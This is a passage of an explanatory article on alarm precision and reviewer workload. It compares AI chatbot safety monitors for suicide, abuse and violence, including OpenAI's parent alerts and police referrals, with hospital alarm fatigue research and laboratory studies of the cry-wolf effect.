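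Base rates are hard to measure because the obvious method, running a monitor and counting its alarms, includes false alarms in the count. Someone who did this with the example monitor on a million turns would estimate a base rate of 1.04%, about 20 times too high. A more accurate estimate requires people to read a sample of the alarms, plus a sample of unflagged conversations to find the misses. With a base rate of 0.05%, a random sample of 600 messages would usually contain no real cases.

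OpenAI's figure for users counts explicit signs of planning or intent, while its figure for messages also counts implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The Ash clinicians also looked for self-harm without suicidal intent. Part of the gap between 0.05% and 1% therefore comes from these different definitions and from whether each group counted messages or conversations, in addition to differences between the two products' users.

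### When reviewers can't keep up

In September, the Ash audit sent a conversation to clinicians if at least one of four readings was positive, unless the live classifier had already caught it. Two psychologists read each conversation, and a third settled disagreements. For the December batch, Stamatis and colleagues required three positive readings because the September threshold had produced more false alarms than the clinicians could sustainably review.

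| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Positive readings needed | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Already caught by the live classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed by clinicians | 45 | 35 |
| Precision of the clinicians' queue | 16% | 51% |

The number of conversations that clinicians read and found harmless fell from 231 to 33. Confirmed cases fell by only ten. The batches come from different months, so the change in threshold may not explain that drop.

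The higher threshold seems to miss few real failures. In three of September's 45 confirmed cases, all involving self-harm and not suicide, the chatbot had not provided crisis resources. The judge had flagged each of those three at least three times, so December's rule would have caught them too. Another 318 September conversations had only one or two positive readings, and none was a failure of this kind. The true failure rate among such conversations could still be as high as about 0.9%.

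The live classifier probably raises false alarms as well. Across the two months, it and the judge both flagged 456 conversations, which the clinicians did not read because the audit was designed to find what the classifier had missed. If all 456 contained suicidal or self-harm content, they and the 80 confirmed cases would make up 2.7% of all conversations. A random sample of 600 should then have included about 16 such conversations, but the blinded clinicians found six.

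Stamatis and colleagues moved their threshold because of staffing, which is hard to avoid when danger is rare. Almost all alarms are then false, so the number of alarms is roughly the number of cases multiplied by the false alarm rate. A team that can read 1,200 alerts per million turns is therefore limited to a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. At that rate, the example monitor misses 54% of dangerous turns, whether or not the team finds that acceptable.

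At ChatGPT's scale, even a 1% false alarm rate per user would produce too many alerts for people to review practically. If a monitor assessed each of 800 million users once a week and caught 75% of those with signs of suicidal planning, it would flag 900,000 of the 1.2 million such users, along with about 8 million others. Reading every alert, at ten minutes each, would take about 37,000 full-time reviewers. A company could hire more people, raise the threshold, or have another automated check discard most of the alerts before a person sees them. The last two options save labour but could miss more users with signs of suicidal planning.

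### Fewer flags for the same catch

A better classifier can reduce the workload without this trade-off. In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for child sexual abuse material that scores images instead of conversations, but the same arithmetic applies. OpenAI estimated that it would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the company's existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The same report said that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse. This follows from the first figure, because if the same number of correct flags comes from 52 flags instead of 100, the share that are correct is 1.9 times as high.

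Two companies that tested the classifier early reported different results. At fal, a platform for AI-generated media, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, which makes video software, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The difference doesn't show that the classifier worked better at fal, because fal's figure covers only high-confidence flags, which raises precision, invideo AI's figure counts bans rather than reviewers' confirmations, and the two companies may see very different amounts of abuse.

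Overall figures can also hide gaps in protection between groups of children. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the classifier's main signal caught 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3% for other racial groups. They credit OpenAI for publishing the gap, since other developers of such classifiers release no comparable figures. A company that looked only at precision would miss this gap, because precision counts only flagged images.

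Human review matters here because of what can follow a flag. OpenAI reports all the child abuse material it finds to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, and immediately bans the accounts involved, according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025). If a careless reviewer confirmed a flag on a family photo, an innocent user could lose their account and be reported for a crime. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that outside organisations can get the new classifier only if they have a way to review flagged content and report it.

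### Alerts to families

OpenAI's notices to parents also pass through human reviewers, which should raise their precision but adds a second point at which a real case could be missed. In October 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a research and advocacy group, tested whether the notices arrive. According to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, the researchers created four ChatGPT accounts for supposed 13-year-olds in the US, the UK, Ireland and Canada, and linked each to a parent account. After at least a day, they used each child's account to ask the same 30 questions, ten each on suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and substance abuse.

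The British and Irish parent accounts each received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian accounts had still received nothing at least five days after the test ended. The Irish account later received a second warning. None of the three warnings concerned eating disorders.

The center said that ChatGPT had failed to notify parents "in almost all cases", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). ChatGPT sent three alerts for 120 questions, but a parent hardly needs a separate alert for each question. Counted by parent, the alerts worked half the time. That count seems fairer for suicide and self-harm, where one warning is enough to start a conversation at home. For eating disorders, the alerts failed on either count.

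The two quick warnings are also evidence against the Youth AI Safety Institute's suspicion that alerts depend on a long history of sensitive conversations, because the British and Irish accounts had no such history. Outsiders can't tell why the other two parents got no warning. The monitor may have missed the conversations, or a reviewer may have dismissed the flags.

The center added that "the stakes are too high for safeguards to fail even once". A monitor whose scores for harmless and dangerous turns overlap can meet that standard only by flagging everything. To catch 99.9% of dangerous turns, the example monitor would have to flag 54% of harmless ones. Parents who received alerts at close to that rate would learn almost nothing from them and might soon stop opening them. Neither group's test measured how often parents receive alerts about teenagers who are fine. Measuring that would require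 a set of test accounts that discuss ordinary worries and sad novels.

False alerts to an adult's trusted contact can cause similar problems. The OECD's *OpenAI Develops ChatGPT Feature to Alert Trusted Contacts During Mental Health Crises* (2026) listed distress and loss of privacy as plausible harms from false alerts. It classed the feature, which OpenAI was still testing, as a potential hazard rather than an incident because nobody had yet reported actual harm.

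### Referrals to the police

Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI passed more than 200 cases to the police or other authorities that quarter. That is about two a day, from a service that already had more than 800 million weekly users a year earlier. Human reviewers assess each case first, so the precision of referrals should be far higher than that of the automated flags. Nobody outside the company can check this, because OpenAI did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges, which countries they went to, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

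A single referral can have serious consequences. In a case that OpenAI cited as evidence of the referrals' value, the company told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The FBI alerted Brazil's justice ministry, and the authorities held the man for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may well have saved a child's life, but if it was a mistake, it led to the detention of an innocent man.

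Precision is especially hard to define for referrals like this one. When police step in before anything happens, nobody can observe what the person would have done otherwise. Neither an arrest nor a release without charge proves whether the person would have attacked.

ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat without a reviewer when the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). Wrongly ending a chat or pausing an account does much less damage than a mistaken referral, but these mistakes will probably affect crime writers more often than other users. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing error rates or the outcomes of referrals.

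Failing to send an alert can do far more harm than a false alarm. About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the attacker's account months before the Tumbler Ridge attack, and some recommended telling the police, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). The company's leaders overruled them. The attacker later killed eight people and injured 27. Telling the police might not have prevented the attack, but it would have given them a chance to try.

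The reviewers could not have known which users would kill. Suppose one in 500 accounts this alarming belongs to a future attacker. Referring all of them would send the police to 499 other people for each attacker they had a chance to stop. Many people would accept that if each referral meant a careful visit from a trained officer, but fewer would if it meant weeks in a cell. Mistaken referrals would also be much harder to count than missed ones. An attack after a missed referral leads to news coverage, apologies and ministerial meetings, while people the police question by mistake have good reason to keep quiet.

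## What hospitals learned from alarms that are mostly false

Hospitals have decades of experience with alarms that are mostly false. A bedside monitor tracks a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen, and raises an alarm when any of these stays outside set limits for a few seconds. Emergencies are rare, but missing one can kill the patient. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, manufacturers choose settings with low specificity, accepting many false alarms.

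Conversation monitors, which check every turn for several kinds of danger, face the same trade-off as hospital alarms and make similar mistakes. A patient brushing their teeth can disturb a heart monitor's electrical signal enough that it looks like a lethal rhythm, and a suicide note written for a novel can look like a real one. Hospitals are a good place to study how false alarms affect the people who have to answer them, because researchers have filmed how nurses respond to bedside alarms.

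### A month of alarms in intensive care

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm in the five adult intensive care units of a San Francisco hospital during March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients raised 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day. A nurse looking after two patients would hear one of their alarms about every four minutes.

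Four nurse scientists then checked all 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythm problems against the full recordings. They judged 88.8% of them false, though the share varied widely by type:

| Alarm | Number | False |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers and stops pumping) | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a fast, potentially lethal rhythm) | 3,861 | 87% |
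| Pause (three seconds without a beat) | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (usually harmless) | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (a very slow rhythm) | 1,260 | 97% |

The alarm for ventricular fibrillation was right two times in three, but a nurse who knew only the overall figure would badly underestimate how often it was right. A single precision figure for a conversation monitor that covers suicide, violence and weapons could mislead reviewers in the same way.

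False asystole alarms also accumulated. They occurred only once in every 91 hours of monitoring, but the average patient spent 104 hours on a monitor, long enough to expect about one.

The alarms were heavily clustered. One patient produced 5,725 of the 12,671, because the monitor's algorithm did not use an electrical lead that showed that patient's heartbeats clearly. Even if all of those alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too. Only 250 of the 461 patients had any of the six types of alarm. If alarms had occurred at random at their average rate, even the shortest stay, 5.3 hours, would have had a 75% chance of at least one.

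Another patient had a persistently irregular heartbeat that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the hospital's default limit of 130. Nobody changed the limit, so the monitor raised more than 30,000 alarms over six days, about 211 an hour, for a condition the staff already knew about. This patient resembles the crime novelist whose ordinary turns score higher than other people's, except that a nurse could have fixed the patient's problem by raising the limit.

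### Correct alarms that need no action

Many bedside alarms are correct but useless. Drew and colleagues confirmed 502 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, but 334 came from one patient whose implanted device was already stopping each episode. Of the other 168, only 12 lasted 30 seconds or more, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. Those 12 were life-threatening emergencies in six patients, five of whom died.

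In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues called an alarm valid if it correctly described the patient's condition, and actionable if it was valid and also led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. They avoided the words "true" and "false" because studies use them inconsistently. They filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital in Philadelphia for 210 hours in 2012 and 2013, and reviewed each alarm on video.

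| | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms for clinical conditions | 1,014 | 1,431 |
| Valid | 76% | 39% |
| Actionable | 13% | 1% |
| Heart rate alarms: valid | 95% | 87% |
| Heart rate alarms: actionable | 1% | 0% |

A critic could therefore call either 24% or 87% of these intensive care alarms false, depending on the definition. Summaries of the field often give only figures based on the broader definition. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) cites the common estimate that 80 to 99% of hospital alarms are false or clinically insignificant. It also describes an older study of 2,176 alarms in a children's intensive care unit, where about 94% were unimportant but only 68% were false. Staff had set off another 26% by handling the patient or the equipment.

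The two kinds of useless alarm need different remedies. The heart rate alarms in Philadelphia were already right about the heart rate, so a better sensor would do little to reduce them, but wider limits might help a lot. Similarly, a conversation monitor that gets better at detecting talk of suicide will still flag the novelist, and to prevent that its designers would have to change what it looks for.

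### Whether frequent alarms slow nurses down

Bonafide and colleagues studied whether nurses respond more slowly after many alarms that needed no action. For potentially critical alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in through a window or door. They compared these times with the number of alarms that needed no action from the same patient's equipment in the previous two hours.

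| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Intensive care: median response | Intensive care: modelled response | Ward: median response | Ward: modelled response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 2.8 min | 9.8 min | 7.7 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 5.3 min | 11.6 min | 11.5 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 8.5 min | 8.3 min | 15.6 min |

The modelled times, from a statistical model fitted to all the responses, rise steadily as alarms increase in both intensive care and the ward, but the ward's median is lowest in the group with the most alarms. The slowdown on the ward came from a minority of very long waits. A quarter of the alarms in that group went unanswered for more than 57 minutes, compared with 18 minutes in the group with the fewest alarms. The intensive care figures for 80 or more alarms are based on only 27 responses.

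A bigger problem is that the study had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload. A hectic afternoon can produce both more alarms and slower responses, even if the alarms have no effect on the nurse's attention. Bonafide and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and called for a larger study.

The researchers filmed 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours on a ward at the same hospital in 2014 and 2015. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that only 50 of the 11,745 alarms, or one in 235, were actionable. This time the analysis accounted for several other influences together, and the number of recent nonactionable alarms made no difference to how quickly nurses responded.

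Nurses with a single patient took 3.5 minutes to respond to an alarm, while those with more than two took 10.6. They responded in 1.2 minutes when the alarm signalled a lethal heart rhythm and in 10.4 minutes for other alarms. They also came sooner if the same child had already had an alarm for a problem that needed treatment.

These are signs that nurses were deciding which alarms could wait, and they seem to have decided well. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports an average response of under a minute to actionable alarms, and HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) notes that no delay endangered any of the 100 children. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because even if none of 50 actionable alarms led to a dangerous delay, the true rate of such delays could still be as high as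 about 6%.

The larger study is better evidence than the first one, and it counts against the idea that a burst of useless alarms dulls a nurse's attention for the next two hours. Useless alarms could still have a slower effect. Nurses in their first year responded in 4.4 minutes, compared with 8.8 for everyone else, and responses slowed a little with each hour of a shift. Years of useless alarms may have worn the experienced nurses down, or experience may have taught them which alarms are safe to leave, but the study's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

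A Dutch study found what looks like widespread neglect of critical alarms in newborn intensive care. For *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) put cameras in the private rooms of ten newborns, covering 99 days of monitoring. The equipment raised 5,967 critical alarms. When no nurse was already in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds only 26% of the time.

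But half of the low-oxygen alarms that sounded with no nurse in the room lasted ten seconds or less, so many ended before a nurse could have got there. Nurses also received every critical alarm on a handheld device, and most of the 56 who answered a questionnaire said they used other information, such as the baby's history, to decide whether to go. They were more likely to go the longer an alarm lasted.

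Joshi and colleagues counted an alarm as clinically relevant if a nurse came within 90 seconds. Any alarm that no nurse came to in that time was counted as irrelevant, so the study can't show how often nurses were wrong about which alarms to answer.

Emergency department staff seem to keep responding quickly to the most serious alarms even when alarms are frequent. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms at three Swedish hospitals. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. Five extra alarms an hour were associated with a one-second delay for low-severity alarms, compared with 128 extra an hour for the same delay for high-severity ones. Confirming an alarm doesn't prove that anyone helped the patient, and the association could again partly reflect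 how busy the department was.

An AI company can hope for similar behaviour from its reviewers only if their alerts are as informative. A nurse on the Philadelphia ward could tell a lethal heart rhythm alarm from a routine one and knew which children had recently needed help. A queue of identical alerts labelled "possible self-harm" would give a reviewer much less information. Laboratory experiments, which can vary an alarm's reliability while holding workload constant, are better suited to explaining why people stop responding.

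### Deaths and questionnaires

Nurses who ignore alarms because most are false will sometimes ignore a real one. Drew and colleagues recount a widely reported case from 2010, in which a patient's monitor gave several low heart rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

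In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued an alert that named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor in alarm-related sentinel events, its term for the most serious patient safety incidents. It then required hospitals to make alarm safety a priority by July 2014.

Investigations like these are good evidence that ignored alarms can kill, but poor evidence of how often this happens, because they start from disasters and leave out the thousands of alarms that staff ignored without consequence. They also group together different failures. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) mentions a patient who died after staff turned off the alarms following an operation and didn't turn them back on, so there was no alarm to ignore.

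Much of the remaining evidence comes from asking nurses. Bråberg and colleagues reviewed 13 studies, including them regardless of quality. In one, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. Others reported headaches, exhaustion and irritation. These answers are direct evidence of how alarms affect nurses, but they are a less reliable measure of response times or missed emergencies.

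In *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms*, Sowan, Tarriela and colleagues (2015) surveyed 39 nurses in a Texas cardiac unit. Of these nurses, 95% agreed that nuisance alarms were frequent, but 49% also agreed that nearly all alarms required action. These answers are hard to reconcile. The unit had installed new monitors two and a half months earlier, and many nurses disliked them, which may have affected their answers.

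*Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between German nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. If exposure to alarms steadily wore nurses down, those who worked more shifts might have reported more fatigue, but the study had only 70 participants and could easily have missed a modest difference. Researchers don't agree on how to measure alarm fatigue, according to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, and haven't established how strongly it depends on the number of alarms.

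### A sepsis score every 15 minutes

The closest hospital equivalent of a conversation monitor is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical records company Epic Systems. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Every 15 minutes, the model uses information from a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. If the score passes a threshold chosen by the hospital, staff get an alert.

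When University of Michigan researchers tested the first version of Epic's sepsis prediction tool on 38,455 hospital stays, it alerted on 18% of stays but still missed 67% of patients with sepsis. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. Epic had published better figures. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two groups defined the onset of sepsis differently. Epic had used billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to a doctor.

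Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four American health systems. It clearly outperformed the first version. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases before they began, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients went on to develop sepsis, depending on the health system.

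Those percentages count each patient once, however many alerts their scores would trigger. When Wong and colleagues assessed every score separately, the workload depended on how soon sepsis had to follow for an alert to count as correct:

| An alert is correct if sepsis begins | Alerts to assess for each correct one |
|---|---|
| At any later point in the stay | 4–8 |
| Within 12 hours | 21–35 |
| Within 4 hours | 24–69 |

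The model and the threshold are the same in every row. A hospital that wants a list of patients to watch might find four to eight alerts per case acceptable, but one that sends a doctor urgently to the bedside could need dozens of visits for each patient about to fall ill. An AI company faces the same choice when it decides whether an alert means that a user may be at risk at some point or needs help right away.

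*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared patient-level and prediction-level results on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. The second version of the model produced six false alerts for every correct one when counted by patient, and 24 when counted by individual prediction.

The model also looked better at telling patients with sepsis from those without when results were counted by patient. The area under its ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.86 by patient and 0.62 by prediction. Part of the gap comes from how researchers choose the scores. For a patient with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which ignores any earlier false alerts. For everyone else they used the highest score of the whole stay, but most of those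 stays were short, with a median under five hours, so there was less time for a false alert. A company that counted conversations with at least one alert could likewise underestimate how much its reviewers have to read.

An obvious remedy is to mute repeat alerts. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that silenced a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one. The rule greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of those that remained were false. In Boston the same rule reduced the area under the curve to 0.53, barely better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues think early false alerts silenced later ones that would have come just before sepsis began.

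The two-hour pause on Claude's crisis banner carries a similar risk. Neither sepsis study tested a rule that would let a much higher score trigger an alert during the pause, but such a rule seems worth trying in both settings.

The Boston hospitals used Epic's general model without adapting it to their patients, while the four health systems in the other study had each tuned theirs. Even with tuning, the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could have had far more false alerts or far more misses than it expected.

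### What reduced the alarms

The easiest fix is to silence alarms that nobody should act on. After their study, Drew and colleagues' hospital turned off the sound for accelerated ventricular rhythm, which needs no treatment according to guidelines. None of the 4,361 alarms for it during the study month had accompanied a cardiac arrest. The hospital expected to avoid more than 4,000 audible alarms a month, only about 1% of the total.

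Some alarms continue after doctors have stopped acting on them. A third of all the alarms in the San Francisco study were for extra heartbeats. Doctors in the 1960s treated these beats with drugs because the beats seemed to lead to lethal rhythms. In 1989 a trial linked the drugs to more deaths than a placebo, and doctors stopped treating the extra beats. Monitors were still reporting them 24 years later, although the hospital in the study had made these alarms silent.

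Short delays can remove far more alarms. Waiting until ventricular tachycardia had lasted ten seconds would have cut the correct alarms for it by 85% and still caught all 12 dangerous episodes. Waiting 30 seconds would have been unsafe, because every episode that long was a cardiac arrest. Monitors also raise alarms for changes in the heart trace that may signal poor blood flow. The guideline threshold for these changes is at least a minute, and 91% of the alarms ended sooner.

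Fernandes and colleagues cite studies in which delays reduced false alarms by 25 to 67%. Across a wider set of measures, the total number of alarms fell by 18.5 to 89%.

Fitting limits to the patient would have helped most with the extreme cases. For the patient with 30,000 alarms, a nurse could have raised the heart rate limit from 130 to 150. Drew and colleagues suggested that the monitor should prompt staff to make such changes when it detects a long run of identical alarms. They also proposed that it report an irregular rhythm only when it starts or stops, which would eliminate thousands of duplicate alarms without hiding a change in the patient's condition.

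Training nurses to handle the existing alarms seems to achieve less. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive care nurses responded effectively to 39% of alarms before they received a manual and 47% afterwards.

Few of these results show that patients were as safe after the change as before. Counting avoided alarms can't show this, since switching off the monitors would also avoid every alarm. Drew and colleagues cite an estimate that lengthening a delay from 5 to 15 seconds would cut alarms by 70%, but it came from reanalysing old recordings, which gave no information on how the longer delay would affect patients. For that reason, they were running a randomised trial of a 20-second delay combined with a lower oxygen limit.

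Safety is also slow to measure when emergencies are rare. The San Francisco units had 12 sustained episodes of ventricular tachycardia in a month, so a change that hid one in ten of them might go unnoticed for a long time.

### Where the parallel with chat fails

A pediatric nurse who doubts an alarm can look at the child and usually tell within seconds whether the child is blue or has just kicked off a sensor. Over hundreds of alarms, nurses also learn which ones to trust. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) found that nurses relied heavily on this kind of context and judged treatment necessary in only 7% of observed responses.

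A reviewer at an AI company has only the text, as the clinicians who audited Ash did, and may never learn what happened to the user. Reviewers may therefore be much slower to develop the skill that let nurses in Philadelphia reach the important alarms in under a minute, if they develop it at all.

Waiting also helps a nurse more than a reviewer. Short delays work so well in hospitals because a loose sensor or a brief dip in oxygen often corrects itself within ten seconds. When a message is worrying, waiting for another one might clear up a misunderstanding, but someone who mentions a plan to die may mention it only once.

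False alarms also affect the person being monitored differently in the two settings. Hospital alarms wake patients and frighten their families, but a nurse who recognises a false alarm carries on with the treatment. When a conversation monitor blocks a request, the user immediately loses the answer, and no one steps in to overrule the mistake. Alarm fatigue doesn't affect automatic blocking, because software responds to every alarm the same way, but users can get tired of being blocked. Unlike most intensive care patients, they can also reword their messages or switch to another service.

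The hospital evidence applies best to alerts that go to people. In some ways, a parent who receives an alert is more like a nurse than a company's reviewer is, because the parent can check on the child in person. But most parents will see too few alerts to learn how far to trust them.

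## Why people stop acting on unreliable alarms

A reviewer may close an alert without reading it because they know from experience that such alerts are almost always wrong, because they have seen so many that a new one barely registers, or because they have too many others to review. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, but the remedy depends on the cause, which was hard to isolate in the hospital studies.

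Rational discounting treats ignoring an alarm as a sensible bet. Suppose that acting on a correct alarm gains G, acting on a false one costs C, and the alarm's precision is p. Acting then pays on average when pG is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as:

p > C / (G + C)

If the benefit of a correct response (G) equals the loss from a wasted one (C), responding is worthwhile when more than half of alarms are correct. If G is 19 times C, it is worthwhile when more than 5% are correct. A rational person who can't tell one alarm from another should respond to every alarm if the share of correct ones is above the cut-off, and to none if it is below.

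When an alarm keeps recurring, people become desensitised and give it less attention, whatever its precision. People may also take an alarm seriously but lack the time to act on it because they have more urgent work.

Here is what each explanation, in its pure form, predicts for the share of alarms that people respond to:

| Change | Rational discounting | Desensitisation | Lack of time |
|---|---|---|---|
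| Higher precision, same number of alarms | Rises | No change | No change |
| Fewer alarms, same precision | No change | Rises | Rises |
| Less other work, same alarms | No change | No change | Rises |

Raising precision (the share of alarms that are real) while keeping the number of alarms constant is therefore the best test of rational discounting. Higher precision helps even if lack of time is the whole problem, because more of the alarms people get to will be real. However, the test cannot distinguish rational discounting from desensitisation if only false alarms dull attention and correct ones restore it, because both then predict a better response when precision rises.

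### Threats that never arrive

The classic laboratory work is in Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* (1984). Participants expected an electric shock at the end of three minutes, with three successive warnings dividing up the wait. Breznitz wanted to know how cancelling the shock would change people's fear and their efforts to protect themselves the next time.

In one version of Breznitz's experiment, participants could protect themselves at any point before the shock. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began, although they could have waited for the third. If people decide this early, a warning system's past record may matter more than how urgent its later warnings sound.

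Studies that cancel a threat after warning people about it can't show whether people ignore later warnings through rational discounting or desensitisation. Each cancellation is evidence that the warnings are unreliable, but it also exposes people to another warning with no consequence. Later researchers directly varied precision, the proportion of alarms that are correct.

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, interrupted participants' tracking task with warnings. Bonuses and penalties encouraged both accurate tracking and quick responses to the warnings. People responded quickly when the warnings' precision was high and mostly slowly when it was low. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, report that in this experiment quick responses predominated at precision levels of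 39% and above, and slow ones at 25%.

At middling to low precision, response times fell into a fast cluster and a slow one. Fading attention would more naturally produce a gradual slowdown, so the clusters suggest that people were choosing between two strategies. Getty and colleagues calculated that these choices were close to optimal for the payments on offer. People earned more if they finished a stretch of tracking before looking at a warning that was probably false. This result strongly supports rational discounting, at least over a short experiment with clear payments.

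### Responding as often as the alarm is right

In other experiments, people's responses tracked the alarms' precision but weren't optimal. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, had 138 students do a demanding task while alarms went off, 25%, 50% or 75% of which were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% responded to all or none.

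Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is an odd strategy. If a quarter of alarms are true, a student who responds to a random quarter makes the right decision 62.5% of the time, while one who ignores every alarm is right 75% of the time. If missing a real emergency is much worse than a wasted response, the best strategy is to respond to every alarm. But matching feels like a compromise, and it catches a quarter of the emergencies.

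*The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation that appears to describe the same students, reports that response rates also changed modestly with the difficulty of the main task and the importance of the alarm. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001), people adjusted only partly to how informative a warning was, and kept responding to worthless warnings until the end of the experiment.

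Averages can make matching look more common than it is. In the first of four experiments by Manzey and colleagues, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, calculating orders for chemicals while an alarm system flagged containers as substandard. Each correct decision about a container earned two points and each wrong one lost two, so students would have scored best by ignoring all alarms with a precision below 50%.

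When 10% of alarms were right, the students ended up responding to about 16% of them. When at least 70% were right, they responded to almost all. Students varied widely when alarms were less reliable, so the low average doesn't mean that each student matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were right. Of the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all.

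This experiment also comes close to the test that separates the explanations. The alarm system had the same hit rate (80%) and false alarm rate (40%) for every student, and the researchers varied precision by changing how many containers were substandard. Those rates imply about 42 alarms per 100 containers when precision was 10% and 73 when it was 90%. The students who saw more alarms responded to a larger share of them. If repetition alone made people stop responding, they would have responded to a smaller share. But they also saw far fewer false alarms, about 7 per 100 containers instead of 38, so the results don't rule out desensitisation to false alarms in particular.

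### When people can check

Most people who receive a safety alert can look into it before they act. Manzey and colleagues let participants in the other three experiments check a container before deciding, though checking took time away from their other work.

| Experiment | People | Could they check? | Other tasks | Main response when 10% of alarms were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No | 1 | Ignored the alarm |
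| 2 | 80 | Yes, in about 8 seconds | 1 | Checked |
| 3 | 60 | Yes, in about 14 seconds | 1 | Checked |
| 4 | 60 | Yes | 2 | Ignored the alarm |

In the second experiment, the cry-wolf effect nearly disappeared. Even at 10% precision, no participant ignored more than 90% of the alarms. Participants made the right decision on 98% of alarms at 10% precision, but on only 82% at 70% precision, because they trusted the more precise alarms enough to act without checking. Nearly doubling the time a check took made little difference.

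When people were given another task, they began ignoring alarms again, but only at the lowest precision. When 30% of alarms were right, people still most often checked them. Rational discounting and lack of time therefore both seem to contribute to ignoring. People check almost every alarm when they have enough time, and ignore the ones least likely to be right when they don't.

Checking reduced the number of orders participants completed. Those whose alarms were right half the time or less completed about 61 orders when they could check, compared with 75 in the first experiment, where checking wasn't possible.

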